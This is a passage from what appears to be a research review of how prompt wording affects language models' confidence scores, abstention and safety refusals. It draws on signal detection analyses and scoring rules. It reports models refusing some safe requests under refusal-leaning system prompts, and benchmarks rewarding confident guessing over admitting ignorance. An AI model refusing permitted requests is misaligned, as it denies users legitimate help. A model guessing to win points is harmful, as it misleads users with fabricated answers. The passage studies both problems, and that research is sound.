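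A likely reason is that chat models often answer a plain question with a full sentence, so a low probability for a two-word answer could reflect a different opening to the reply rather than low confidence in the answer. Consistent with this, mean token confidence rose from 0.185 with the question alone to 0.562 with the short-guess instruction (both after "Answer:"). Base models, which have not had chat training, showed a smaller and less consistent shift, but most of the data for three of the five was lost because they often ignored the requested format.

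Multiple-choice questions provide another check, because even the plainest prompt for them told the model to give only a letter. The ECE gap moved by just 0.027 on average for four of the five models, and no pairing reversed under AUROC. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with ECE shifts of 0.343 on one question set and 0.148 on the other.

### Is the bare question just a poor protocol?

A critic could say that Kim and Kang made the problem look large by including a bad measurement. The model wrote its answer in response to the confidence prompt, but they measured that answer's token confidence after a bare question, to which the model had not given that answer. A careful tester would measure the probability under the prompt that produced the answer, or at least under one that asks for the same kind of reply.

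Their own results support much of this objection. If the comparison starts from the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, moving to the "Guess:" slot shifts ECE by only 0.113 and AUROC by only 0.050. The intervals don't support any of the reversals between those two contexts.

Kim and Kang also tested whether an answer's token confidence depends on the prompt that produced it. They collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and measured the token confidence of both sets in the same contexts. After the bare question, the two sets scored almost equally. In the "Guess:" slot, the answers that the model had written there scored 0.187 higher. An answer therefore gets higher token confidence in the context that produced it.

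They then repeated the main comparison with the second set of answers, which came from neither the bare question nor the "Guess:" slot. Token AUROC was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.775 in the prompt that had produced the answers. Most of the improvement therefore appeared in the "Guess:" slot, even though the model had not written these answers there. The test is imperfect, however, because about 40 percent of the second answers were identical to the first, so the model had in effect produced those in the "Guess:" slot too.

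The objection means that a careful tester should expect a smaller effect, but the case for reporting the full prompt still holds. A tester could describe both a question followed by "Answer:" and a short-guess instruction followed by "Answer:" as "not asking for confidence". Yet the kind of confidence that scored better differed between the two prompts in four pairings under ECE and three under AUROC. Published work doesn't always give enough detail to tell such prompts apart. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found that only 11 had a full description of where the researchers had read the score.

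The choice also affects abstention. A system that withholds answers with a token confidence below 0.5 would probably withhold most answers after a bare question, where the mean confidence was 0.149, and few in the "Guess:" slot, where the mean was 0.732. Kim and Kang therefore recommend setting the threshold with the same prompt that the system will use.

The grading rule can also change the comparison. Requiring an exact match with an accepted answer lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on three of the question sets. After the bare question, this stricter grading changed the ECE gap by 0.181, because accuracy came closer to the low token confidence and further from the high stated confidence. In the "Guess:" slot, both kinds of confidence were already too high, so the gap changed by only 0.005. Other ways of estimating calibration error changed the gap by at most 0.027.

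Kim and Kang hold the answers fixed, so accuracy cannot change when they change the context. Their results show that a confidence score can change a lot while accuracy stays the same, but not how much accuracy would have changed if the models had generated new answers under each prompt.

### The scale for stated confidence

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied the scale that prompts gave models for stating their confidence. They gave six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of its confidence scores. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4 percent of its answers, and about 79 percent of those answers were right.

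Dai and Wang then compared scales that ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, is a ratio meant to show how much of the information available to a model is reflected in its confidence ratings, with 1 as the ideal. Averaged over the six models and a smaller seventh, it was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.82 on 0–20 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100. ECE was also 0.02 to 0.04 lower on 0–20 for each of the six main models. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across all five scales, which isn't surprising, since the models wrote their answers before their ratings and only the instruction about ratings changed.

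The benefit of the 0–20 scale is less certain than these figures suggest. The usual efficiency ratio has a denominator based on performance on the task itself. The paper's formulas compute both the numerator and the denominator from the confidence ratings, so a gain of 0.06 is hard to interpret. The ECE gain depends on how the answers are binned. With ten equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's error on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054, but with bins that held equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The same change of bins reduced Llama-4-Maverick's improvement from 0.033 to 0.003. AUROC would have been a useful check, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

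Scales with unusual limits had clearer effects. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, efficiency fell for every model. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. The models used a few numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster changed its efficiency by only 0.01 on the general-knowledge questions. This comparison covers one model on one set of questions, but it again suggests that changing the format can matter more than adding wording that leaves the scale unchanged.

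### Whose answer the model rates

Stated confidence also depends on how the tester presents the answer. Kim and Kang put answers they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. TriviaQA, one of their question sets, accepts several forms of many answers. Models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. Across all the question sets, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46 percent of pairs both got the same confidence. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer on TriviaQA, the wrong answer got slightly more confidence than the correct one.

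Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer to a multiple-choice question the same but changed who appeared to have given it. They placed the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked the model for its confidence in the answer, using P(True), a percentage or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

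Across six open models, presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence by an average of 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. With phrases, the increase was 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.461 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 0.076 to 0.222, depending on the method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and recommend that testers present a model's answer as user input before asking how confident it is.

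"Ownership" may not be the right word for what they measured. They asked about all four options for every question, so the model would not have chosen at least three of the four answers presented as its own. The wording also differed slightly between prompts, with "your answer" in one percentage prompt and "the answer" in the other. Kim and Kang's experiment comes closer to testing authorship, because every answer appeared in the same place and the model was not told who wrote it. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer only 0.044 more confidence than another model's. The two studies mostly used different models, but together they suggest that an answer's place in the conversation matters more than who wrote it.

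The recommended prompt reduced ECE by an average of 0.098 to 0.261, depending on the method, but it may have done so simply by lowering confidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The totals averaged 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. With ratings this inflated, almost any prompt that lowers them will improve ECE. For percentages, ECE fell by 0.179 and confidence by 0.181. For phrases, ECE fell by 0.261 and confidence by 0.268. We would expect such close agreement if the prompt mostly removed overconfidence without improving discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, which could show whether discrimination improved, but they saw no clear difference in how confidence changed for right and wrong options.

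### Styles of prompt

Other researchers compare whole prompt styles, such as giving worked examples or asking the model to reason first. Changing the style can change the answers as well as the confidence in them, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect on confidence as Kim and Kang's does. But they are closer to what happens when a developer rewrites a prompt.

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 models with four prompt styles. They compared a plain request for a short guess with a prompt containing six worked examples, using the five largest models and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The examples reduced the ECE of token confidence in every model, from 0.42 to 0.27 on average, but they also reduced the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, from 0.71 to 0.60. This area is larger when a model's most confident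 answers are its most accurate ones, and it also tends to grow with accuracy. Worked examples usually raised accuracy in this study, so the fall in area suggests that token confidence ranked the answers less well.

The 2025 study nevertheless recommends worked examples, because its main method obtains confidence from a small separate model that uses the answers of all five large models to predict which are right. With worked examples, the area for one version of this method rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Adding worked examples therefore improved the ranking from one source of confidence but worsened it for another.

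Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another. The questions covered every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, from subjects such as medicine and river ecology. The models answered "Yes" or "No" and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a prompt can bring a model's confidence closer to its average accuracy without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their example is Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, prompted to reason briefly. The table compares that prompt with one that gives little more than the variables' names.

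| Graph | ECE, names only | ECE, with reasoning | AUROC, names only | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal Gasifier | 0.521 | 0.059 | 0.541 | 0.405 |
| COVID | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.398 | 0.661 |
| Hepar2 | 0.533 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.423 |
| Munin1 | 0.523 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.382 |

Coal Gasifier fits the conclusion well, since ECE improved greatly while AUROC got worse. On the other three graphs AUROC rose too, so confidence did become more informative. But on Hepar2 and Munin1 it remained below 0.5, which means that wrong answers still tended to get higher confidence than right ones. (Kumar and colleagues square the gap in each bin, so their ECE values are not comparable with those of Kim and Kang.)

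The very low AUROC values may come from misinterpreted confidence numbers. Few pairs in these graphs have a direct causal link, so most correct answers are "No". With the names-only prompt, Gemma-4-E4B seldom answered "Yes" and was usually right. But squared gaps above 0.5 mean that its confidence was typically more than 0.7 away from its accuracy, so its stated confidence must have been very low. The model may have written something like "No, 10" to mean a 10 percent chance of a causal link, while the tester took the number as confidence in "No". If so, the request for reasoning changed how the model used the number, and the improvement in ECE is weak evidence of how well it recognizes its own errors.

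Token confidence moved in the opposite direction. On the COVID graph, its ECE rose from 0.011 with the names-only prompt to 0.590 with reasoning, and its AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.500. Token confidence therefore had a much better ECE than stated confidence with the names-only prompt, but a much worse one with reasoning. This looks like an extreme case of the reversals that Kim and Kang found, but the two scores did not always describe the same answer. Kumar and colleagues paired token confidence with the more probable of "Yes" and "No", which could differ from the answer that the model wrote. Across the seven smaller models, 54.9 percent of these more probable answers were right, compared with 70.9 percent of the written ones. Some of the reversal may therefore come from differences between the answers rather than from how the tester measured confidence.

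## The view that wording moves the threshold for answering, not the knowledge behind it

If a model abstains on 20 percent of questions under one prompt and 60 percent under another, the second prompt may raise the confidence it needs to answer without changing its knowledge. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes this idea precise enough to test.

### Two distributions and a threshold

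In a typical perception experiment, a listener hears bursts of noise and must judge whether each contains a faint tone. A tone makes a burst seem stronger on average, but the noise varies, so some bursts without a tone seem stronger than some with one. The listener has to choose a threshold and answer "yes" when a burst seems stronger than that. A lower threshold catches more tones but also causes more false alarms. Two people with equally good hearing can therefore answer "yes" at very different rates if they choose different thresholds.

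For abstention, the tester finds out which questions the model gets right when it has to answer. The model's confidence tends to be higher on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong, but the confidence levels of the two groups overlap. The model answers when its confidence is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The hit rate *H* is the share of the first group that it answers, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of the second.

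In the simplest version, confidence has a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The two averages lie a distance *d′* apart. If zero is the midpoint between them and the threshold is at *c*, then *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*FA*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*, where *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations. Subtracting and adding these equations gives

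$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures discrimination. Under these assumptions it carries the same information as AUROC, and a *d′* of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86. The criterion (*c*) gives the position of the threshold, and a higher *c* means more abstention.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when it has to answer. The tester then tries a lenient prompt ("answer unless you have no idea") and a strict one ("answer only if you are certain").

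| Prompt | Answered, of the 600 | Answered, of the other 400 | Abstention rate | Overall accuracy | Attempted accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 560 | 200 | 24% | 56% | 74% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Strict | 300 | 27 | 67% | 30% | 92% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The abstention rate nearly triples, overall accuracy falls by 26 points, and accuracy on attempted questions rises by 18 points. Yet the model separates the two groups equally well under both prompts. Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index has a similar purpose, since it should stay the same when only the abstention rate changes.

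A related measure, meta-*d′*, is based on confidence ratings that the listener gives after each "yes" or "no". It is the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, a version of which Dai and Wang used to compare confidence scales. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this ratio has no clear meaning for open questions, because *d′* is computed from choices between two fixed alternatives and the model never makes such a choice. If a tester substitutes right and wrong answers for that choice, the numerator and denominator come from the same table, and the ratio stays close to 1 however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the study but later replaced it.

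### Does abstention follow confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues treat abstention as a two-stage process in which a model forms some confidence in an answer and then compares it with a threshold. In Phase 1 of their four-phase experiment, models had to choose one of four answers, which measured their confidence before any prompt mentioned abstention. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. In Phase 3 the researchers altered a model's internal activity, and in Phase 4 they stated a threshold in the prompt.

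GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6 percent, answered 30.0 percent correctly and got 13.4 percent wrong. Its token confidence from Phase 1 helped predict which questions it would decline. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77 percent. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor that Kumaran and colleagues tried, including question difficulty and how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned. The other models showed the same pattern with different thresholds. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38 percent.

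These results support the two-stage account, but confidence and abstention were only loosely linked. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent, and abstaining at random would have left it unchanged. If GPT-4o's preferred answers were the same in both phases, it answered 47 percent of the questions it could get right and 37 percent of those it would get wrong, which implies a *d′* of about 0.26. Its token confidence was apparently much more informative, with a reported AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If a model with that AUROC declined the 56.6 percent of questions on which it was least confident, it would get more than 90 percent of the rest right. The reported AUROC may be too high, as the paper gives Gemma's as 0.81 in one analysis and 0.62 in another. Even so, GPT-4o seems to have used its confidence inefficiently when deciding whether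 to answer.

The estimate of *d′* is rough because some of the preferred answers changed. GPT-4o ranked a different answer highest in Phase 2 on 18 percent of the questions. This counts against the view that wording moves only the threshold, since a change of threshold alone would not change the ranking of the four answers. Many of the changes may have been between answers that were almost tied. Qwen 80B, for instance, kept its first choice on 90 percent of the questions it answered in Phase 2 but on only 77 percent of those it declined.

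The theory's single scale of confidence is also a simplification. Verbalized confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after controlling for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A prompt could therefore change abstention by changing the weight of each kind of confidence, without moving a threshold.

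### Steering confidence inside the model

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to the abstention option and 25 on which the preference was weak. The difference between Gemma's average internal activity on the two sets gave a direction, which they added to or subtracted from its activity while it answered 500 other questions.

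Without steering, the model abstained on about 28 percent of questions. This rose to 66.5 percent with the strongest steering toward low confidence and fell to 7.0 percent with the strongest steering toward high confidence. From the first extreme to the second, accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. So steering greatly changed how often the model answered, but the extra answers were only somewhat less accurate than the ones it already gave.

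Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, to compare two explanations. Steering might have moved confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, or changed how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1 percent of the effect to the first route and 26.2 percent to the second, and conclude that steering acted mainly on confidence.

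However, the first route is hard to distinguish from the outcome. The researchers measured it as the change in the gap between the highest probability among the four answers and the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best answer. A change in this gap is therefore almost the same as a change in abstention. If steering had only made Gemma more inclined to abstain, which is a shift in the threshold, the analysis would have counted much of that as a change in confidence. The experiment shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but the split between 67 and 26 percent is weak evidence of whether that direction represents confidence or caution.

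### Thresholds stated in the prompt

Phase 4 is the most relevant to wording. The prompt asked the model to judge privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. If this number exceeded a stated threshold, the model was to give its answer. Otherwise it was to reply "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the 1,000 questions with eleven thresholds from 0 to 100 percent.

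GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions it declined. The threshold and confidence had effects of similar size. But GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds literally. When its confidence was 80 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only about one point for each 10-point increase in the threshold.

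Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the policy and left the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence kept its predictive power. But that confidence was measured with a different prompt and was the same number at every threshold, so it could not reflect any change the instruction caused. Its predictive power supports only the weaker claim that some of the original ranking survived.

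Confidence measured during Phase 4 did change with the instruction. It correlated so closely with abstention (−0.91) that the stated threshold added little to predicting when the model would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues think this confidence measure already reflects the decision to abstain, which is plausible because any probability given to "5", the abstention option, is taken from the four answers. Token confidence read from a prompt with an abstention option therefore reflects both what the model believes and how willing it is to answer, so a tester may mistake the effect of a stricter instruction for a loss of knowledge.

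### The prompt chosen for Gemma

The standard Phase 4 prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the stated threshold reached 80 percent, and only 34.4 percent of the time at higher thresholds. The threshold had no statistically clear effect (*p* = 0.086).

Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases that kept the meaning and the answer format. With the threshold at 100 percent, 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80 percent. The researchers used the paraphrase with the highest rate, 100 percent, for the main Gemma experiment. Its differences from the original look trivial. For example, one prompt describes seeking "the advice of an oracle LLM", and the other describes accessing an oracle LLM "for help".

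This choice was reasonable because the standard prompt had failed to get Gemma to follow the instruction, and the researchers wanted one that worked before studying how it worked. At a threshold of 100 percent, the instruction calls for abstention on practically every question, since a model can hardly be more than 100 percent confident. The researchers also selected the prompt for abstention at a single threshold, not for a link between abstention and confidence, so the selection did not guarantee that Phase 1 confidence would predict which questions Gemma declined.

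Choosing a prompt that reached 100 percent abstention at the top of the range made it much more likely that Gemma's abstention would rise with the threshold. Such a prompt will show a strong effect unless it also produces heavy abstention at the bottom of the range. Gemma's results are therefore evidence that the model can follow stated thresholds under a suitable wording, but not that it usually does. Seven of the 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates of 80 percent or less even at the threshold where the model should have abstained almost every time. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained too seldom. Their conclusion that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models, and in Gemma's case a prompt, that had already shown enough abstention to study.

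The discarded prompts may matter more here than the one the study kept. Ling and colleagues found that renaming the "Unknown" option changed abstention by only a few points, but these paraphrases, though also surface changes, raised it from about a third to as much as 100 percent. Under the standard prompt, Gemma mostly did not use the number it was supposed to use. The paraphrase seems to have changed whether Gemma followed the instruction, rather than its knowledge or caution, so a shift in the threshold is not the obvious explanation. Computing *d′* and *c* for all 20 prompts would have tested the threshold view directly, but the main analysis includes only the selected prompt.

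### System prompts and safety refusals

The clearest claim that prompts move the criterion more than they change sensitivity comes from research on safety refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt. In one family the instruction was to answer directly, and in others it was to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default for doubtful cases.

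In this study, a hit means refusing an unsafe request and a false alarm means refusing a safe one, so a lower criterion (*c*) means more refusals. Partial eta squared is the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. Prompt family had a partial eta squared of .286 for the criterion and .080 for sensitivity. The clarity factor had values of .188 and .014, and its effect on sensitivity was not statistically significant.

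These effect sizes make the contrast between criterion and sensitivity look larger than it is in the units of signal detection theory. The average criterion was 0.553 with the prompts that favored answering and 0.302 with those that favored refusal, a difference of 0.25. Average sensitivity was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told models to rely on evidence, a similar difference of 0.21. Sensitivity has a lower partial eta squared largely because *d′* is a noisier estimate. With similar uncertainty in the hit and false-alarm rates, the sampling error of *d′* is about twice that of *c*.

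The better argument for the conclusion is that all 13 models had a lower criterion with the refusal prompts than with the answering prompts, whereas sensitivity rose in some models and fell in others. The practical effect was modest. At a typical sensitivity, the shift in the criterion would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73 to 81 percent and of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent.

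The prompts changed the policy, so they were partly instructions to shift the criterion. The results also concern safety refusals, which depend on detecting harm, and may not apply to abstention, which depends on detecting gaps in the model's own knowledge. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, while the open models received 850 each. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on matched sets of requests and found criterion effects in the same direction, although the absolute estimates changed.

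The scoring might also account for some of the changes in sensitivity, because it counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse even when the request is unsafe. A model that replaced a refusal with a question would therefore appear worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Prompts that encouraged clarification increased the rate of such questions from 32.3 to 47.4 percent. The replies were also hard to classify. One human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 replies from the three strongest models.

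### Decisions to act

Two other studies from autumn 2026 separate sensitivity from the criterion in tasks where the evidence is in the prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scored the evidence in each case from −3 to 3. The researchers defined a model's sensitivity as the slope of its "yes" rate against this score, and its criterion as the score at which the fitted rate crossed one half.

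The researchers moved the criterion by steering, then trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. In Qwen3-8B, this training moved the criterion from 2.33 to −2.11, making the model much readier to act, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models had a statistically significant change in sensitivity, but sensitivity may still have changed. Mistral-24B's slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42, just short of the study's cutoff for significance, and the researchers could rule out changes larger than 0.12 in only two of the models.

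Dong and colleagues also caused part of this stability by choosing steering strengths that kept sensitivity close to its starting value. Five other benchmarks, which they did not use to choose the strength for this training, provide better evidence. On all five, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value while the criterion moved toward action. A model's readiness to act can evidently change with little effect on its ability to tell when action is warranted.

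In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced "a wise choice" with phrases such as "appropriate" or "the right tool". At least 15 of 16 models stayed on the cautious side, although the typical criterion moved by between 0.08 and 0.87, and the ranking of models by sensitivity stayed much the same. But when the question was reversed, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched from seeming cautious to seeming eager, because they had mostly been answering "no" to everything. A criterion estimated from a single wording can therefore reflect a preference for a particular word. An abstention test has the same weakness if a model tends to give or avoid the reply "Unknown" for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

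### Stated base rates

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after its training as an assistant. An added sentence gave the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80 percent. A higher stated share should make a model more inclined to answer "AI" without making it better at telling the texts apart.

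| Change to the prompt | Average change in *c* | Average change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 percent | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Reversing the order of the two answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Adding the sentence about shares | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The averages ignore the direction of each change, so random error alone would keep them above zero. Even so, the change in *d′* between 20 and 80 percent was statistically clear in 28 of 72 comparisons. In 24 of the 72, the criterion could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Answers varied enough for a fair test in 14 comparisons. The criterion shifted clearly in all 14, and *d′* shifted clearly in three, by 0.10 on average.

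This is good evidence that a prompt can move the criterion much more than sensitivity, and it includes a surface change, the order of the answers. But a shift of 0.14 is not trivial for models that were often close to guessing. For comparison, training as an assistant lowered *d′* by an average of 0.34 in the same study. Laubrock therefore averaged over both answer orders and compared models only on identical prompts. The judgments also depend on clues in a text the model has just read, not on facts it has to recall.

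The size of the criterion shift also depended on wording. An ideal observer who learns that the share of AI texts is 80 percent instead of 20 should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77. The models' log-odds moved by 0.18 to 1.40 before assistant training, and in five of the six models they moved by 3.67 to 10.93 after it. In the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the same information but named the share of human texts first. Even where wording mainly affects the threshold, two equivalent instructions can move it by very different amounts.

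### Factual answers and unequal spread

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied signal detection theory to factual questions, but varied the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and not the wording. Cacioli predicted, before collecting the data, that changing the temperature would shift the threshold and leave discrimination unchanged. Across 168,000 answers from three small models, the threshold did shift, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, also rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest. Accuracy fell, and on one question set the Llama 3 base model dropped from 59.2 to 33.6 percent.

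The prediction failed because a language model produces the answers that the tester grades, and a new temperature can change those answers, as can a new prompt. In a perception experiment, by contrast, the listener hears the same sound whatever threshold they use. Unless the tester holds the model's answers fixed or also collects forced answers under each wording, a change in *d′* could reflect a new set of right and wrong answers rather than a change in how well the model recognizes its errors.

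Cacioli also found that confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones, whereas the simple formula for *d′* assumes equal spread. Let *s* be the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for right ones, *μ* the distance between the averages and *t* the threshold, both in units of the wrong-answer spread, with *t* measured from the wrong-answer average. The formula then gives

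$$z(H) - z(FA) = s\mu + (1 - s)\,t$$

The calculated *d′* now depends on the threshold. If *s* is 0.6, raising the threshold by one standard deviation adds 0.4 to *d′*, even though the model discriminates as well as before. This error could account for some of the small shifts in *d′* in prompt experiments, and it could also hide a real change by making *d′* look constant.

How much this matters for language models is uncertain. Estimates of *s* for the three models were 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78 at a temperature of 1. In the later study, Cacioli grouped confidence scores differently, corrected the grading, and obtained 0.78, 0.91 and 1.18 for the same models on the same questions. If *s* is 0.91, moving the threshold by one standard deviation would change the calculated *d′* by only 0.09.

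The corrected grading also changed other results. The original software had often marked an answer wrong when the correct name appeared inside a longer sentence, which understated one model's accuracy by 13.3 points. Cacioli withdrew the claim, made in earlier versions of the study, that more accurate models had less informative confidence. With the corrected grades, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised accuracy but hardly changed how informative confidence was in three of four models, the exception being the Llama 3 base model. This is closer to the separation expected under the threshold view, although the prompt wording still did not change.

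Unequal spread cannot explain every change in discrimination. Laubrock calculated *d′* from the full ranking of texts, which does not depend on the model's threshold. AUROC does not depend on it either, so a moving threshold alone cannot explain the rise in AUROC that Kim and Kang found when they read the same answers in a different prompt.

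## The view that abstention should follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt

If a prompt can move a model's threshold for answering, someone has to choose that threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that test-makers should choose it and state it in the prompt. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), develops the argument and adds an experiment with four leading models.

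### Why no abstention rate is right without a rule

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Guessing can't lower a model's score on such a test, and even a one percent chance of a point is better than the zero it gets for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, which favors versions that guess.

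Penalties for errors would discourage guessing, but the right penalty depends on the use. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. If the test-maker doesn't disclose the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and testers with different penalties will rank the same models differently. The ranking of two OpenAI models changes in this way on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

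| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini has the higher overall accuracy. If each error loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, at −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini. When the prompt includes the rule that declining earns no points, GPT-5-mini also gets more questions right than o4-mini. That instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by 61.7 percentage points but raised its overall accuracy by only 5.8.

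These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing which questions to decline. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, it was right on 43 percent of the questions it answered. If it did equally well on those questions when told never to abstain, only about 9 percent of its additional answers were right. On PopQA, by contrast, Zong and colleagues' results imply that it could have correctly answered about 36 percent of the questions it declined.

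Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that follows a stated rule might still guess when a question comes without one, and a test without a rule is closer to ordinary use. Some testers already state a rule that encourages guessing. In its prompt for *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revised set of SimpleQA questions, Epoch AI tells the model that the task is "a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty, which amounts to a confidence threshold of zero.

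### From a threshold to a penalty

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns zero. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To put this break-even point at a threshold *t*, the tester sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

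$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 3(0.2) = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70 percent, the average is 0.7 − 3(0.3) = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to two thirds and make answering the better choice at 70 percent.

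The tester can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which are the scores under the penalty rule. Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in their experiment because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75 percent of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

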